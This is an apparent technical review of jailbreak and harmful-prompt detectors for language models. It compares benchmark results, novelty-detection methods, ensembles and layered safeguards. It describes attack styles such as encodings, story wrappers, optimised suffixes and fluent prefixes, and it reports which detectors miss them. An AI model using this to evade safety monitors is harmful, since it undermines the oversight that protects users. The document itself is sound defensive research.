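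Their benchmark, BELLS, starts from 990 plain prompts, divided equally between benign, borderline and harmful, and covers 11 categories of harm. The researchers turned these prompts into more than 5,000 jailbreak versions by encoding the text (for example, replacing each letter with another), wrapping it in a story, or having another language model rewrite it repeatedly. They gave six general-purpose models a simple instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

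| System | Jailbreaks detected | Plain harmful requests detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose models** | | | |
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Grok 2 | 89.0% | 84.0% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% |
| **Purpose-built systems** | | | |
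| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

The headings of the two detection columns in the paper's main table seem to be swapped, since the figures under "adversarial" match the paper's separate results for plain requests. The table above corrects this.

Mariaccia and colleagues use "specialised" to describe systems built for moderation or security, such as Prompt Guard, not systems with a separate detector for each category of attack. Prompt Guard is a general detector. BELLS therefore compares single detectors that were trained differently, and provides no direct evidence about specialist ensembles.

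The overall BELLS ranking depends heavily on how the benchmark weights its results. Half of the score comes from avoiding false alarms, a quarter from detecting jailbreaks, and a quarter from detecting plain harmful requests. A program that never raised an alarm would score 0.5, not far below Prompt Guard's 0.646. GPT-4 came first with 0.926, and all six general-purpose models ranked above all five purpose-built systems.

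Counting plain harmful requests puts some of the products at a disadvantage, because their makers designed them to recognise jailbreaks and injections. Mariaccia and colleagues chose the test because a deployed filter must handle every kind of misuse. That standard is reasonable for a buyer who wants only one filter, but a poor result doesn't show that a product fails at its own task. On jailbreaks alone, LLM Guard caught 79.9% with no false alarms on plain benign prompts, while DeepSeek V3 caught 60.5% with a false alarm rate of 0.7%.

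LLM Guard did well on stories and rewritten prompts but failed on simple encodings such as Base64, which converts text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. It also tended to flag harmless questions in a jailbreak template, and the false alarm rates in the table don't count these. It seems to have learned to detect the form of certain jailbreaks, largely regardless of what the prompt asked for. Whether the extra false alarms matter depends on the service. Few people ask for a recipe in a jailbreak template, but someone writing fiction may well use elaborate role-play.

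BELLS can't show whether the general-purpose models recognised attacks that were new to them, because the models' developers haven't published the full training data. That data could easily include well-known jailbreak templates and encoded text. If it does, the models did well because their training covered far more attacks. That would still fit the results on varied training data. The ability to decode and understand a prompt would also help, since a harmful request keeps its meaning when it is encoded or put in a different template.

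#### Newer models

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a wider choice of purpose-built systems. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers. One jailbreak dataset wrapped 620 harmful and 100 benign requests in the same 13 techniques, so a system that flagged every jailbreak template would also raise many false alarms.

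The general-purpose models no longer had a clear overall lead. On plain harmful requests and harmful answers, the best systems of both kinds caught 93% to 96%, with similarly low false alarm rates, and the purpose-built ones were typically about five times faster. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models had a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false alarm rate, but the leading closed models cost 10 to 100 times as much to run. On prompt injections, purpose-built detectors took the top two places.

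Waibl and colleagues conclude that these results don't fit the "bitter lesson". Within a family of models, greater general ability did not predict a higher detection rate, although newer or larger models raised fewer false alarms.

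## Detecting unfamiliar inputs without examples of the attack

The specialists and the general detector all missed U2, the very long prompt with a hidden instruction, because nothing in the known attacks linked length with harm. A novelty detector scores how much an input differs from a reference set, so it can flag an attack that has nothing in common with earlier ones. Network anomaly detectors have long worked this way, and several jailbreak detectors from 2025 and 2026 apply the same idea to a language model's activations.

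### Unfamiliar compared with what

A detector can only measure how unfamiliar an input is relative to a reference set of examples, so the meaning of a high score depends on that set. An input unlike all the examples in a benign reference set may well be an attack. An input unlike all the known attacks fits no existing attack category, but the same is true of nearly every benign input. The one-class specialists in the 21-attack ensemble used attacks as their reference sets, so they raised an alarm when an input resembled those attacks rather than when it was unfamiliar.

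The table gives both distances for the three-feature example.

| Input | Distance from the benign centre | Distance from the nearest known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign centre | 0 | 0.80 |
| Known attacks A and B | 0.80 | 0 |
| U1, both techniques | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| U2, very long prompt | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Harmless long contract H | 0.75 | 1.10 |

A detector that flags everything more than 0.4 from the benign centre catches both unseen attacks, which no detector in the earlier versions of this example did. It also flags H and the harmless request for a murder-mystery game, which is 0.45 from the centre. The second column doesn't help distinguish attacks from benign inputs, because U1 is closer to the known attacks than the benign centre is, and U2 and H are almost equally far from the known attacks.

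Raising the threshold to 0.78 would let H through and still catch all four attacks. But this works only because H is slightly shorter than U2. A slightly longer contract would raise an alarm, and a weaker version of attack A, with an odd-character score of 0.7, would get through. The defender could instead add long contracts to the reference set. H would then look familiar, but so would U2, which is only 0.05 away from H.

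### Scores from a classifier

A defender who already has a classifier can get a novelty score from it at almost no cost. A classifier with several classes usually computes a raw score *z* for each class and converts these scores to probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed detecting unfamiliar inputs using the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class. This probability tended to be lower for inputs from a different source than the training data, so a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. But it can't be read as the chance that the classifier is right. A classifier trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

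Converting raw scores to probabilities discards their overall size. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2020, keeps it:

*E* = −log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

A higher energy means a less familiar input. Three invented inputs to a classifier with the classes "benign", "A" and "B" show how the two scores can disagree.

| Raw scores (benign, A, B) | Highest probability | Energy |
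|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 4 | 0.965 | −8.04 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | −4.04 |
| 0, 4, 4 | 0.495 | −4.70 |

The first two inputs have the same highest probability, although the second has much weaker support for every class. Energy ranks the second input as the least familiar. Highest probability ranks the third as the least familiar, because the classifier splits the probability between A and B. This split is hardly a problem for a defender, since A and B are both attacks and an alarm is right either way.

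Both scores also depend on what the classifier has learned. A classifier that ignores length computes the same raw scores for U2 as for the benign centre, so neither the highest probability nor the energy distinguishes them.

A jailbreak detector called FJD uses a similar signal. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, put an instruction to answer affirmatively before the prompt and measure the protected model's confidence in the first token (piece of text) of its answer. The method adds almost no computation, but it needs a confidence threshold. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, set that threshold using benign and plainly harmful prompts, without jailbreaks, and tested FJD on three jailbreak techniques. Its average accuracy was 76% on Llama 3, 51% on Vicuna and 56% on Mistral. About half the test prompts were attacks, so the last two results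 are close to guessing.

### Distances that allow for ordinary variation

Plain distance treats a difference of 0.5 in length the same as a difference of 0.5 in odd characters, even if benign prompts vary far more in length. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If *μ* is the average of the reference set and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary separately and together, the squared distance of an input *x* is

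*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

When the features vary independently, this is the same as dividing each difference by that feature's standard deviation before squaring and adding. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lee and colleagues applied the method to a neural network's activations. They computed the average activations for each known class and scored each input by its distance to the nearest average.

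Suppose that benign prompts have a standard deviation of 0.1 for odd characters, 0.1 for role-play wording and 0.4 for length. Attacks A and B are then 8 units from the benign centre, and U1 is 9.9. H is only 1.9 away, so a threshold of 3 no longer flags it, but U2 is 2.0 away and is no longer flagged either. The better description of benign prompts removes both the false alarm on H and the detection of U2, because the two prompts differ very little in length, the only feature that makes either of them unusual.

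### Rejecting inputs that fit no class

An ordinary classifier has to put every input in one of its classes, however strange the input is. Open-set recognition lets it answer "none of these". Scheirer and colleagues set out the problem in 2013 in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They defined open space as the region far from any training example and measured the risk of a classifier's claims about it:

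open-space risk = (accepted region that lies in open space) / (whole accepted region).

Training then has to keep both open-space risk and the number of mistakes on known examples low. The specialist for attack A that flags every prompt with an odd-character score above 0.5 has a high open-space risk, because most of the region it flags is far from A. Scheirer and colleagues' method adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so that the classifier accepts only inputs that fall between them. This region still extends without limit in other directions.

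OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult published in 2016, lets a neural network reject inputs that don't fit any known class. It finds the average raw scores for each known class and fits a statistical distribution to the distances of the training examples farthest from that average. When a new input is unusually far from a class's average according to this distribution, OpenMax lowers the input's raw score for that class and adds the amount removed to the score of an extra "unknown" class. Say an input has raw scores of 4 for benign, 1 for A and 0 for B, which ordinarily give it a 94% probability of being benign. If it is so far from the benign average that OpenMax keeps only a quarter of the benign score, that score falls to 1, "unknown" receives 3, and the probability of "unknown" becomes 76%.

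A defender still has to decide what to do with the unknown inputs. They may include both new attacks and new kinds of benign use, and open-set recognition does not distinguish between the two.

### Artificial anomalies

Another approach is to train on substitutes for the missing attacks. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, the substitutes are real examples from unrelated datasets, and training pushes the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it processes them. Ghosh and Schwartzbard used random data as substitutes in training their networks for anomaly detection. However, random examples may be so unlike normal use that a detector learns little from them about where normal use ends.

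*Using Artificial Anomalies to Detect Unknown and Known Network Intrusions* (Fan, Miller and colleagues, 2001) uses artificial anomalies that lie close to real data. The researchers had first tried making a rule learner treat anything its rules did not cover as anomalous, and forcing it to learn narrower rules, but neither worked well. A learner normally draws only the boundaries it needs to separate the classes in its training data, so it has no boundaries to draw when there is only one class.

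Their algorithm takes a real connection, changes the value of one feature and labels the result "anomaly". It does this most often for features with rare values. If the most common value of a feature occurs 900 times and another value occurs 10 times, the algorithm picks 900 − 10 = 890 connections at random. In each, it replaces the feature's value with one that is neither the original nor the rare value. This is meant to stop the learner from including a small, sparse group of normal connections in a much larger region that contains few real examples. The method assumes that the training data are complete enough that a connection close to the real ones, but not among them, is abnormal.

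Fan and colleagues trained a rule learner on normal connections from the KDD Cup data and about as many artificial anomalies. The training data contained no attacks. They then tested the model on 22 types of attack.

| Category | Attack connections flagged | Types with the highest and lowest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Denying service | 94.31% | back 100%, teardrop 0% |
| Access from outside | 66.67% | password guessing 100%, spy 0% |
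| From user to root | 47.06% | buffer overflow 100%, perl 0% |
| Probing a network | 1.34% | portsweep 4.81%, nmap 0% |
| All attacks | 94.26% | |

The overall detection rate is almost the same as the rate for denial-of-service attacks because denial-of-service floods make up most of the data. If each category counted equally, the rate would be 52%. The paper's abstract also overstates how many attack types had more than half their connections flagged. It gives the share as over 77%, but the detailed results show 13 of 22, or 59%. The 77% is the share of attack types that set off at least one alarm.

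Fan and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" of 2.02%, which is the share of alarms that were benign, not the share of benign connections that raised an alarm. Only about a fifth of the connections in this sample are benign, so the model flagged roughly 8% of benign connections. By this estimate, the model flagged a smaller share of probes than of benign connections, and flagging 8% of all connections at random would have caught more probes.

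#### Known attacks plus an anomaly class

The researchers also built a single model with a class for normal traffic, a class for each known attack and a class called "anomaly". They sorted the attacks into 13 groups by the features needed to detect them, then added the groups to the training data one at a time. At each step they made new artificial anomalies and tested the model on the attack types not yet added.

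Over 12 such steps, the model labelled at least half the connections as anomalies in 92 of 122 tests of a missing type (75%). These tests overlap heavily because a type that joined the training data late is counted many times. The anomaly class also helped detect known attacks. In 76 of the 88 cases where the rules for a known attack missed some of its connections, the anomaly class caught nearly all the rest or at least made up for a very low detection rate. Adding the artificial anomalies hardly changed how well the model recognised known attacks.

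The combined model also had a lower false alarm rate, at about 1% or less, compared with roughly 8% for the model trained without attacks. Training on real attacks apparently helped the combined model place the boundary of normal traffic. Both rates would probably be higher elsewhere, because the benign training and test connections came from the same simulated network and the KDD data contain many duplicates.

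### Why networks rarely used anomaly detection

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why so few real networks relied on anomaly detection despite so much research on it. They argued mainly that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter trains on both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has only examples of normal use and has to treat them as complete, which they never are on a real network.

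Sommer and Paxson also described several practical difficulties. Traffic varies so much, even within one network, that normal traffic is hard to define. Good public data for testing are scarce. Operators need to know whether activity is harmful, but an alarm shows only that it is unusual, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. For example, the unfamiliar sender addresses in Mahoney and Chan's experiment were a sign of attack only in the simulated traffic.

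Errors are also more serious than in most uses of machine learning, because an analyst has to investigate every false alarm. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless inputs. For every 10,000 inputs, it will raise on average about 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

This calculation applies to any detector. The result is worse for novelty detectors because they tend to have higher false alarm rates and their alarms don't identify the attack. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using this approach to choose a narrow task, know exactly which threat they were looking for and study what the detector's alarms meant. Giacinto and Roli's separate models for each network service partly fit this advice, since normal traffic to a mail server is easier to describe than normal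 traffic in general.

The shortage of data is less of an obstacle for language models, because large public collections of benign prompts exist. The variety of ordinary use is probably a bigger obstacle. People paste in contracts, write fiction, ask about crime and invent new tasks, and a prompt filter can't easily be limited to one kind of use.

### When unfamiliar inputs cannot be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues studied the problem mathematically. They call it learnable if some method, trained only on ordinary inputs, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible detector as the amount of training data grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

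Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably without examples of the attack is impossible, under fairly general conditions, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, two defenders might have identical benign training data, but one will face attacks that look like long contracts and the other will not. The best threshold on length is different for each, but neither can determine from its data which situation it is in.

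Learning can still fail without the overlap if there are infinitely many possible inputs, outliers can be of any kind, and the detector can draw only boundaries of limited complexity. Fang and colleagues also prove that learning is possible under stricter conditions, for instance when there are finitely many possible inputs, no overlap, and a set of possible detectors rich enough to draw any boundary required.

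The theorems concern guarantees against every possible outlier, so a novelty detector can still do well on the attacks that actually occur. The role of overlap is useful to defenders because they can change the overlap by choosing different features. H and U2 are nearly indistinguishable by length, but a feature that measured whether a document contains instructions to the model would separate them easily.

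### Jailbreak detectors that never train on jailbreaks

Recent papers often describe a jailbreak detector as needing no attack data, which usually means that it trains without examples of jailbreak techniques. Most of these detectors still use plainly harmful requests or a written list of harmful topics, which provide considerable information about what attackers want. Among new attacks, the detectors are therefore best prepared for those that use a new technique to pursue a known goal.

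#### ALERT

Lin and colleagues trained their detector, ALERT, on benign and plainly harmful prompts. It is technically a general detector because it learns a boundary between two classes, but its test attacks all use techniques missing from the training data. Like Fomin's probe, it uses the protected model's activations. It takes them from the fourth layer, an early layer where the researchers found large differences between benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts.

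Within that layer, the model multiplies two lists of numbers, one of which acts as a gate on the other. ALERT reads both lists before the multiplication. The researchers found that the signs of harm were in largely unrelated positions in the two lists, so multiplying the lists tends to weaken the signal. A separate classifier reads each list, and ALERT averages the two classifiers' outputs.

ALERT also gives less weight to tokens that are far from the average benign or harmful token. This is nearly the reverse of novelty detection, which would flag the strange text in a jailbreak template. ALERT reduces the influence of that text so that the harmful request inside the template is easier to detect.

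On one benchmark with Llama 3 as the protected model, reading the fourth layer's ordinary activations gave 49% accuracy on attacks from AutoDAN, a program that writes jailbreaks automatically. Switching to the two separate lists raised accuracy to 94%, and the token weights raised it to 98%.

The paper reports accuracy and F1 but not false alarm rates. The XSTest test is small enough to work out the number of false alarms from them. It has 40 attacks of each type and 39 benign prompts written to resemble the harmful ones in structure and topic.

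| Protected model | AutoDAN caught | Adaptive Attack caught | CodeChameleon caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 3 of 39 (8%) |
| Mistral | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 1 of 39 (3%) |
| Vicuna | 26 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 11 of 39 (28%) |

Adaptive Attack optimises its text against the model, and CodeChameleon hides the request in a programming task. ALERT caught nearly all of both, which is good evidence that knowledge of harmful requests can carry over to new techniques. It did much worse on Vicuna, where it flagged more than a quarter of benign prompts and missed a third of the AutoDAN attacks. With only 39 benign prompts, each one flagged adds 2.6 percentage points to the false alarm rate, so the test can't show whether ALERT would work at a false alarm rate of 1%.

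#### JailDAM

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) protects vision-language models without access to their activations. It uses GPT-4o to turn written content policies into about 40 short concepts for each category of harm, such as "money laundering" or "identity theft". CLIP, which represents text and images in the same form, converts the concepts into a memory bank. JailDAM then measures how similar each input's text and image are to every concept.

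The novelty detector is an autoencoder, a small network that compresses this list of similarities and tries to rebuild it. It trains only on safe inputs, so it learns to rebuild the patterns they produce. A large error in the rebuilt list means the input relates to the harmful concepts in an unusual way, and JailDAM flags the input.

The memory bank also changes during use. When a new input triggers an update, JailDAM finds the stored concepts closest to the input and subtracts a weighted sum of them from it. The remainder replaces the least-used concept. The paper is inconsistent about the trigger. Its overview describes an update when the input has low similarity to the memory, but its formula triggers one when the highest similarity, after conversion to a probability, is above a threshold. On one benchmark, the updates raised the AUC from 0.904 to 0.947. Because of the updates, an input's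 score may depend on earlier inputs, so a defender can't treat each result as independent.

Nian and colleagues report an overall AUC of 0.955 for JailDAM on 528 jailbreaks and 218 benign inputs, but no detection rate or false alarm rate for the detector alone. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested JailDAM on similar attacks and found average AUCs of 0.63 and 0.59 in tests with two protected models. It also flagged 27% and 21% of harmless inputs that looked sensitive. Neither paper explains the gap, which could come from different safe training data or a different order of test inputs. Still, an AUC that drops from 0.955 to around 0.6 when another group tests the detector is weak support for using it.

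#### High AUC, no detections

LoD, the detector in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, also uses an autoencoder. At each layer of the protected model, a simple classifier estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. The classifiers train on 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful inputs. The autoencoder then learns from 320 safe inputs how these probabilities normally change from layer to layer. A jailbreak may look safe at the output but still produce an unusual pattern in the middle layers.

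| Protected model | Average detection rate, six attacks, 1% false alarms | MML detected, 1% false alarms | AUC on MML |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 48.7% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 76.4% | 0% | 0.93 |
| CogVLM | 71.7% | 0% | 0.88 |

MML hides a harmful request in mirrored text and a scrambled word list, which the model has to put back together. LoD caught none of these attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%, even though its AUC on them was fairly high. For example, if every attack scored above 95% of benign inputs and below the other 5%, the AUC would be 0.95, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms would miss every attack. When the threshold was loosened to flag about 10% of benign inputs, LoD's F1 scores on MML rose to between 0.91 and 0.96, which implies that it caught roughly 90% or more of the attacks.

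MTK, the detector Zhang and colleagues propose, has the same weakness at strict thresholds. At each layer of the protected model, it ranks its benign and harmful reference examples by distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones. A benign prompt usually has benign neighbours at every layer, so these averages stay low. A jailbreak tends to be closer to harmful examples at some layers and to benign ones at others. An outlier detector fitted only to benign prompts then flags any prompt whose sequence of averages is unusual.

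GCG attacks add odd, optimised text to a harmful request. MTK detected 93% of them at a false alarm rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. Its average AUC over ten attacks was between 0.92 and 0.95 on the four models tested.

MTK's AUC on SAA, the fixed-template attack, was 0.94 with Llama 3, but in Tehabsim and colleagues' test on the same model, MTK caught almost none of these attacks. The two tests used different benign prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable. They need not conflict, though, because prompts built on a single template could all have similar scores just below the threshold.

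#### Unfamiliar benign inputs

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, object that one-class jailbreak detectors tend to confuse unseen benign inputs with malicious ones. The false alarm on contract H was the same kind of error, and Sommer and Paxson made much the same complaint about networks.

LoD provides more encouraging evidence. It scored questions about art, computer science and mathematics, topics unlike those in its training data. The average scores were close to those for the usual safe test inputs and well below the average for any attack. But the paper gives no false alarm rates for these questions, and a low average doesn't rule out false alarms, which come from the highest scores.

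Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about preventing shoplifting. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, MTK flagged only 2% of these questions, while a detector that uses a second language model to judge the prompt flagged 55%. The comparison gives MTK an advantage because a quarter of its benign reference examples came from the same collection as the test questions. When the researchers added such questions to the training data of seven other detectors, all seven raised fewer false alarms on them. The language-model judge's rate fell from 55% to 26%. However, most of the seven also caught fewer attacks.

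An input can also be unfamiliar because its goal is new. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes FrameShield, which compares how a prompt frames its request with how benign prompts frame theirs. When goals were missing from the reference data, its accuracy and F1 stayed close to those for familiar goals. Because FrameShield relies on framing, an unfamiliar framing would be a harder test than an unfamiliar goal.

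### Whether a few known attacks help

Ye, Chen and Zheng warned in 2021, in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, that using examples of some attacks to train a novelty detector can make it worse at finding other kinds. They compared the detection rates of detectors trained with and without labelled anomalies, at the same false alarm rate. Adding labelled anomalies improved detection of some classes and reduced it for others, depending on how those anomalies were related to normal data and to the anomalies in the test.

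The three-feature example shows how the harm could arise. Training on examples of attack A may increase the weight on odd characters and reduce it on everything else. If the weight on length fell by half, U2's distance from the benign centre would drop from 0.80 to 0.40, and a detector that flags distances above 0.4 would miss it.

Other studies found clear benefits from labelled anomalies. In *ADBench*, a large comparison from 2022, Han and colleagues found that most methods with labels for 1% of the anomalies did better than the best method without any. But the labelled anomalies came from the same datasets as the test anomalies, so this is mainly evidence about known kinds of anomaly. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, by Ruff and colleagues (2020), is more relevant to unseen attacks. They took labelled anomalies from one class of images, tested on that class and eight others, and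 still found an improvement on average. The average can improve even if detection gets worse for some classes, so these results don't contradict Ye and colleagues.

LoD ran a similar test with jailbreaks, adding plainly harmful examples to the autoencoder's training and penalizing it for rebuilding them too well. The table gives the AUC before and after this change for two attacks, MML and JOOD. JOOD changes harmful inputs into unusual forms.

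| Protected model | MML | JOOD | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.965 → 0.991 | 0.967 → 0.946 | 0.982 → 0.985 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.925 → 0.961 | 0.989 → 0.900 | 0.984 → 0.973 |
| CogVLM | 0.880 → 0.991 | 0.968 → 0.901 | 0.971 → 0.971 |

On CogVLM, the average hardly moved while MML improved by 11 points and JOOD fell by almost 7.

Fan and colleagues' combined model also had mixed results on network traffic. After the first group of known attacks was added to the training data, detection of probes still missing from the data rose from 1.3% to 32.9%, while detection of missing denial-of-service attacks fell from 94.3% to 84.8%. As more groups were added, the detection rate for missing attacks from outside varied between 0% and 100%. Some of this variation comes from changes in which attacks were missing and from the small number of examples in some categories.

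## Combining detectors: any-alarm rules, routing and stages

Specialists, general detectors and novelty detectors miss different attacks, so a defender may want to run several together. The simplest way to combine them is an any-alarm rule, which flags an input whenever at least one detector does. MoJE uses this rule at its usual threshold, and the looser version of the 21-attack network ensemble in effect does too. The rule catches every attack that any of its detectors would catch alone, but it also raises all their false alarms.

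### How false alarms add up

Suppose that each of *k* detectors flags a share *a* of benign inputs, and that their errors are independent. A benign input gets past one detector with probability 1 − *a* and past all of them with probability (1 − *a*)ᵏ. The false alarm rate of the whole ensemble is therefore

1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ.

Ten specialists with a false alarm rate of 0.5% each give 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. Twenty would give 9.5%.

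If the errors aren't independent, the total false-positive rate still can't exceed *k* × *a*, which is 5% for the ten specialists. It reaches that limit only if no two specialists flag the same benign input. If all ten always flag the same inputs, the total stays at 0.5%. Independent errors are therefore close to the worst case, and a defender who knows nothing about the overlap can add up the rates to get an upper limit.

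Each of the ten specialists has to run at about 0.1% to keep the total at 1%. The defender can also divide the 1% unevenly. For example, ten specialists at 0.05% each and a general detector at 0.5% give a total of at most 1%.

Another option is to require at least two alarms. If ten independent specialists each flag 0.5% of benign inputs, only about 0.11% of benign inputs will set off two or more. But an attack that only one specialist recognises will get through, which defeats much of the purpose of having specialists. The network ensemble's stricter rule, which also required detectors to agree, cut false alarms but missed most of the new attacks.

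### The base-rate argument

A false alarm rate of 4.9% may sound tolerable, but attacks are usually rare. If *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks and *d* is the detection rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *a*).

Suppose a million inputs include 1,000 attacks and the defender detects 90% of them. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the defender gets 900 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 8% of alarms are real. At 4.9%, the defender gets nearly 49,000 false alarms, and only about 2% of alarms are real even if all 1,000 attacks are caught.

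Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduced this argument to the field. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm or test result without considering how rare real cases are. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. A detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore such a system.

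The installation is hypothetical, and Axelsson presented its attack rate as an assumption. If attacks are more common, a defender can accept more false alarms. False alarms also matter less where an alarm only triggers a quick second check, because the calculation concerns the effort of checking them. For an any-alarm ensemble with human analysts, though, it shows how much extra checking the added specialists create. If one detector with a 0.5% false-alarm rate would catch 600 of the 1,000 attacks, and ten together would catch 900, the other nine add 300 real alarms and almost 44,000 false ones, or about 146 false alarms for every extra attack caught.

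### What stricter thresholds cost

A defender can avoid those false alarms by raising every threshold, but this lowers detection of unseen attacks more than of known ones. A specialist usually scores its own attack well above any sensible threshold. An unseen attack that only partly resembles it tends to score in the middle, where a small change in the threshold is most likely to determine whether the attack is detected.

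To roughly estimate the effect, suppose a detector's scores for each kind of input follow a bell curve, all with the same spread. Suppose also that, compared with benign inputs, known attacks score 5 standard deviations higher on average and an unseen class scores 2.5 higher.

| False alarm rate of the detector | Known attacks caught | Unseen class caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 57% |
| 0.5% | 99.2% | 47% |
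| 0.1% | 97.2% | 28% |

A single detector allowed a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 57% of the unseen class. One of ten specialists, limited to 0.1%, would catch 28%. Detection of known attacks hardly falls, so a test on known attacks alone would show almost no loss from the stricter thresholds.

The ensemble can make up the loss if the new attack resembles several known ones. If three specialists each catch 28% of the new attack's examples independently, together they catch about 63%, slightly more than the single detector. If all three miss the same examples, the ensemble still catches only about 28%. The comparison therefore depends on how many specialists respond to the new attack and how often they miss the same examples.

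Real detectors' catch rates can fall just as much. Tehabsim and colleagues' Llama-2 probe caught about half as many unfamiliar jailbreaks with a 1% false alarm target as with a 5% target.

### When detectors make the same errors

Under an any-alarm rule, the ideal second detector flags the same benign inputs as the first but catches the attacks the first misses. It then adds protection with few new false alarms. If both detectors miss the same attacks, the second adds little protection.

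When two detectors miss shares *p* and *q* of attacks, the share that gets past both is

*p* × *q* + *ρ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. Two detectors that each miss 30% of attacks will together miss 9% if *ρ* is 0, but 19.5% if it is 0.5 and the full 30% if it is 1.

People who recommend stacking safeguards around a language model often assume that very different methods will make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this assumption in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*

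#### Seven safeguards around one model

The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna, an older open model with weak safety training, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. Five of the safeguards can block a prompt:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds very improbable
- a simple statistic that looks for strange pieces of text
- a guard model with eight billion parameters, tuned to judge prompts and answers against a safety policy
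- two activation probes, which read a middle layer and an early layer of Vicuna

The other two change how Vicuna answers. One adds a system prompt that encourages refusals, and the other sends the model several randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote.

The researchers presented the requests in three forms. The plain version leaves the request unchanged. The suffix version adds the same string of odd text to every request. For the fluent version, a search that adapts to each safeguard chooses ordinary sentences to put in front of the request.

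| Safeguard | Fluent jailbreaks blocked | Suffix jailbreaks blocked | Plain requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Strange-text statistic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Middle-layer probe | 0% | 22% | 89% |
| Early-layer probe | 0% | 0% | 21% |

The likelihood filter behaves like a pure specialist, since it blocked every suffix prompt and nothing else. All 100 suffix prompts ended in the same string, so the perfect score is limited evidence of how well the filter detects suffixes. The guard model is a general detector and was the only safeguard that blocked most prompts of all three kinds, but its performance varied by attack. When another language model rewrote the harmful requests, 19% of the attempts succeeded despite the guard, compared with 3% for the fluent search, although the rewriting attack tried only a thirtieth as many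 prompts.

#### How far the misses overlapped

For each safeguard, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests the fluent search could get answered. Excluding the guard model, the correlation between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a similar average correlation, 0.62, because Vicuna answers some harmful requests more readily than others, whatever safeguard is present. Allowing for these differences between requests removed 71% of the average correlation between pairs of safeguards.

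Those figures come from different prompts for each safeguard. The researchers also tested every safeguard on the same 800 fluent jailbreaks. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, the strange-text statistic blocked seven, the middle-layer probe blocked 30 and the guard model blocked 786. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 because both missed every prompt. A detector that never responds to an attack adds no protection against it, even if its method is very different from the others.

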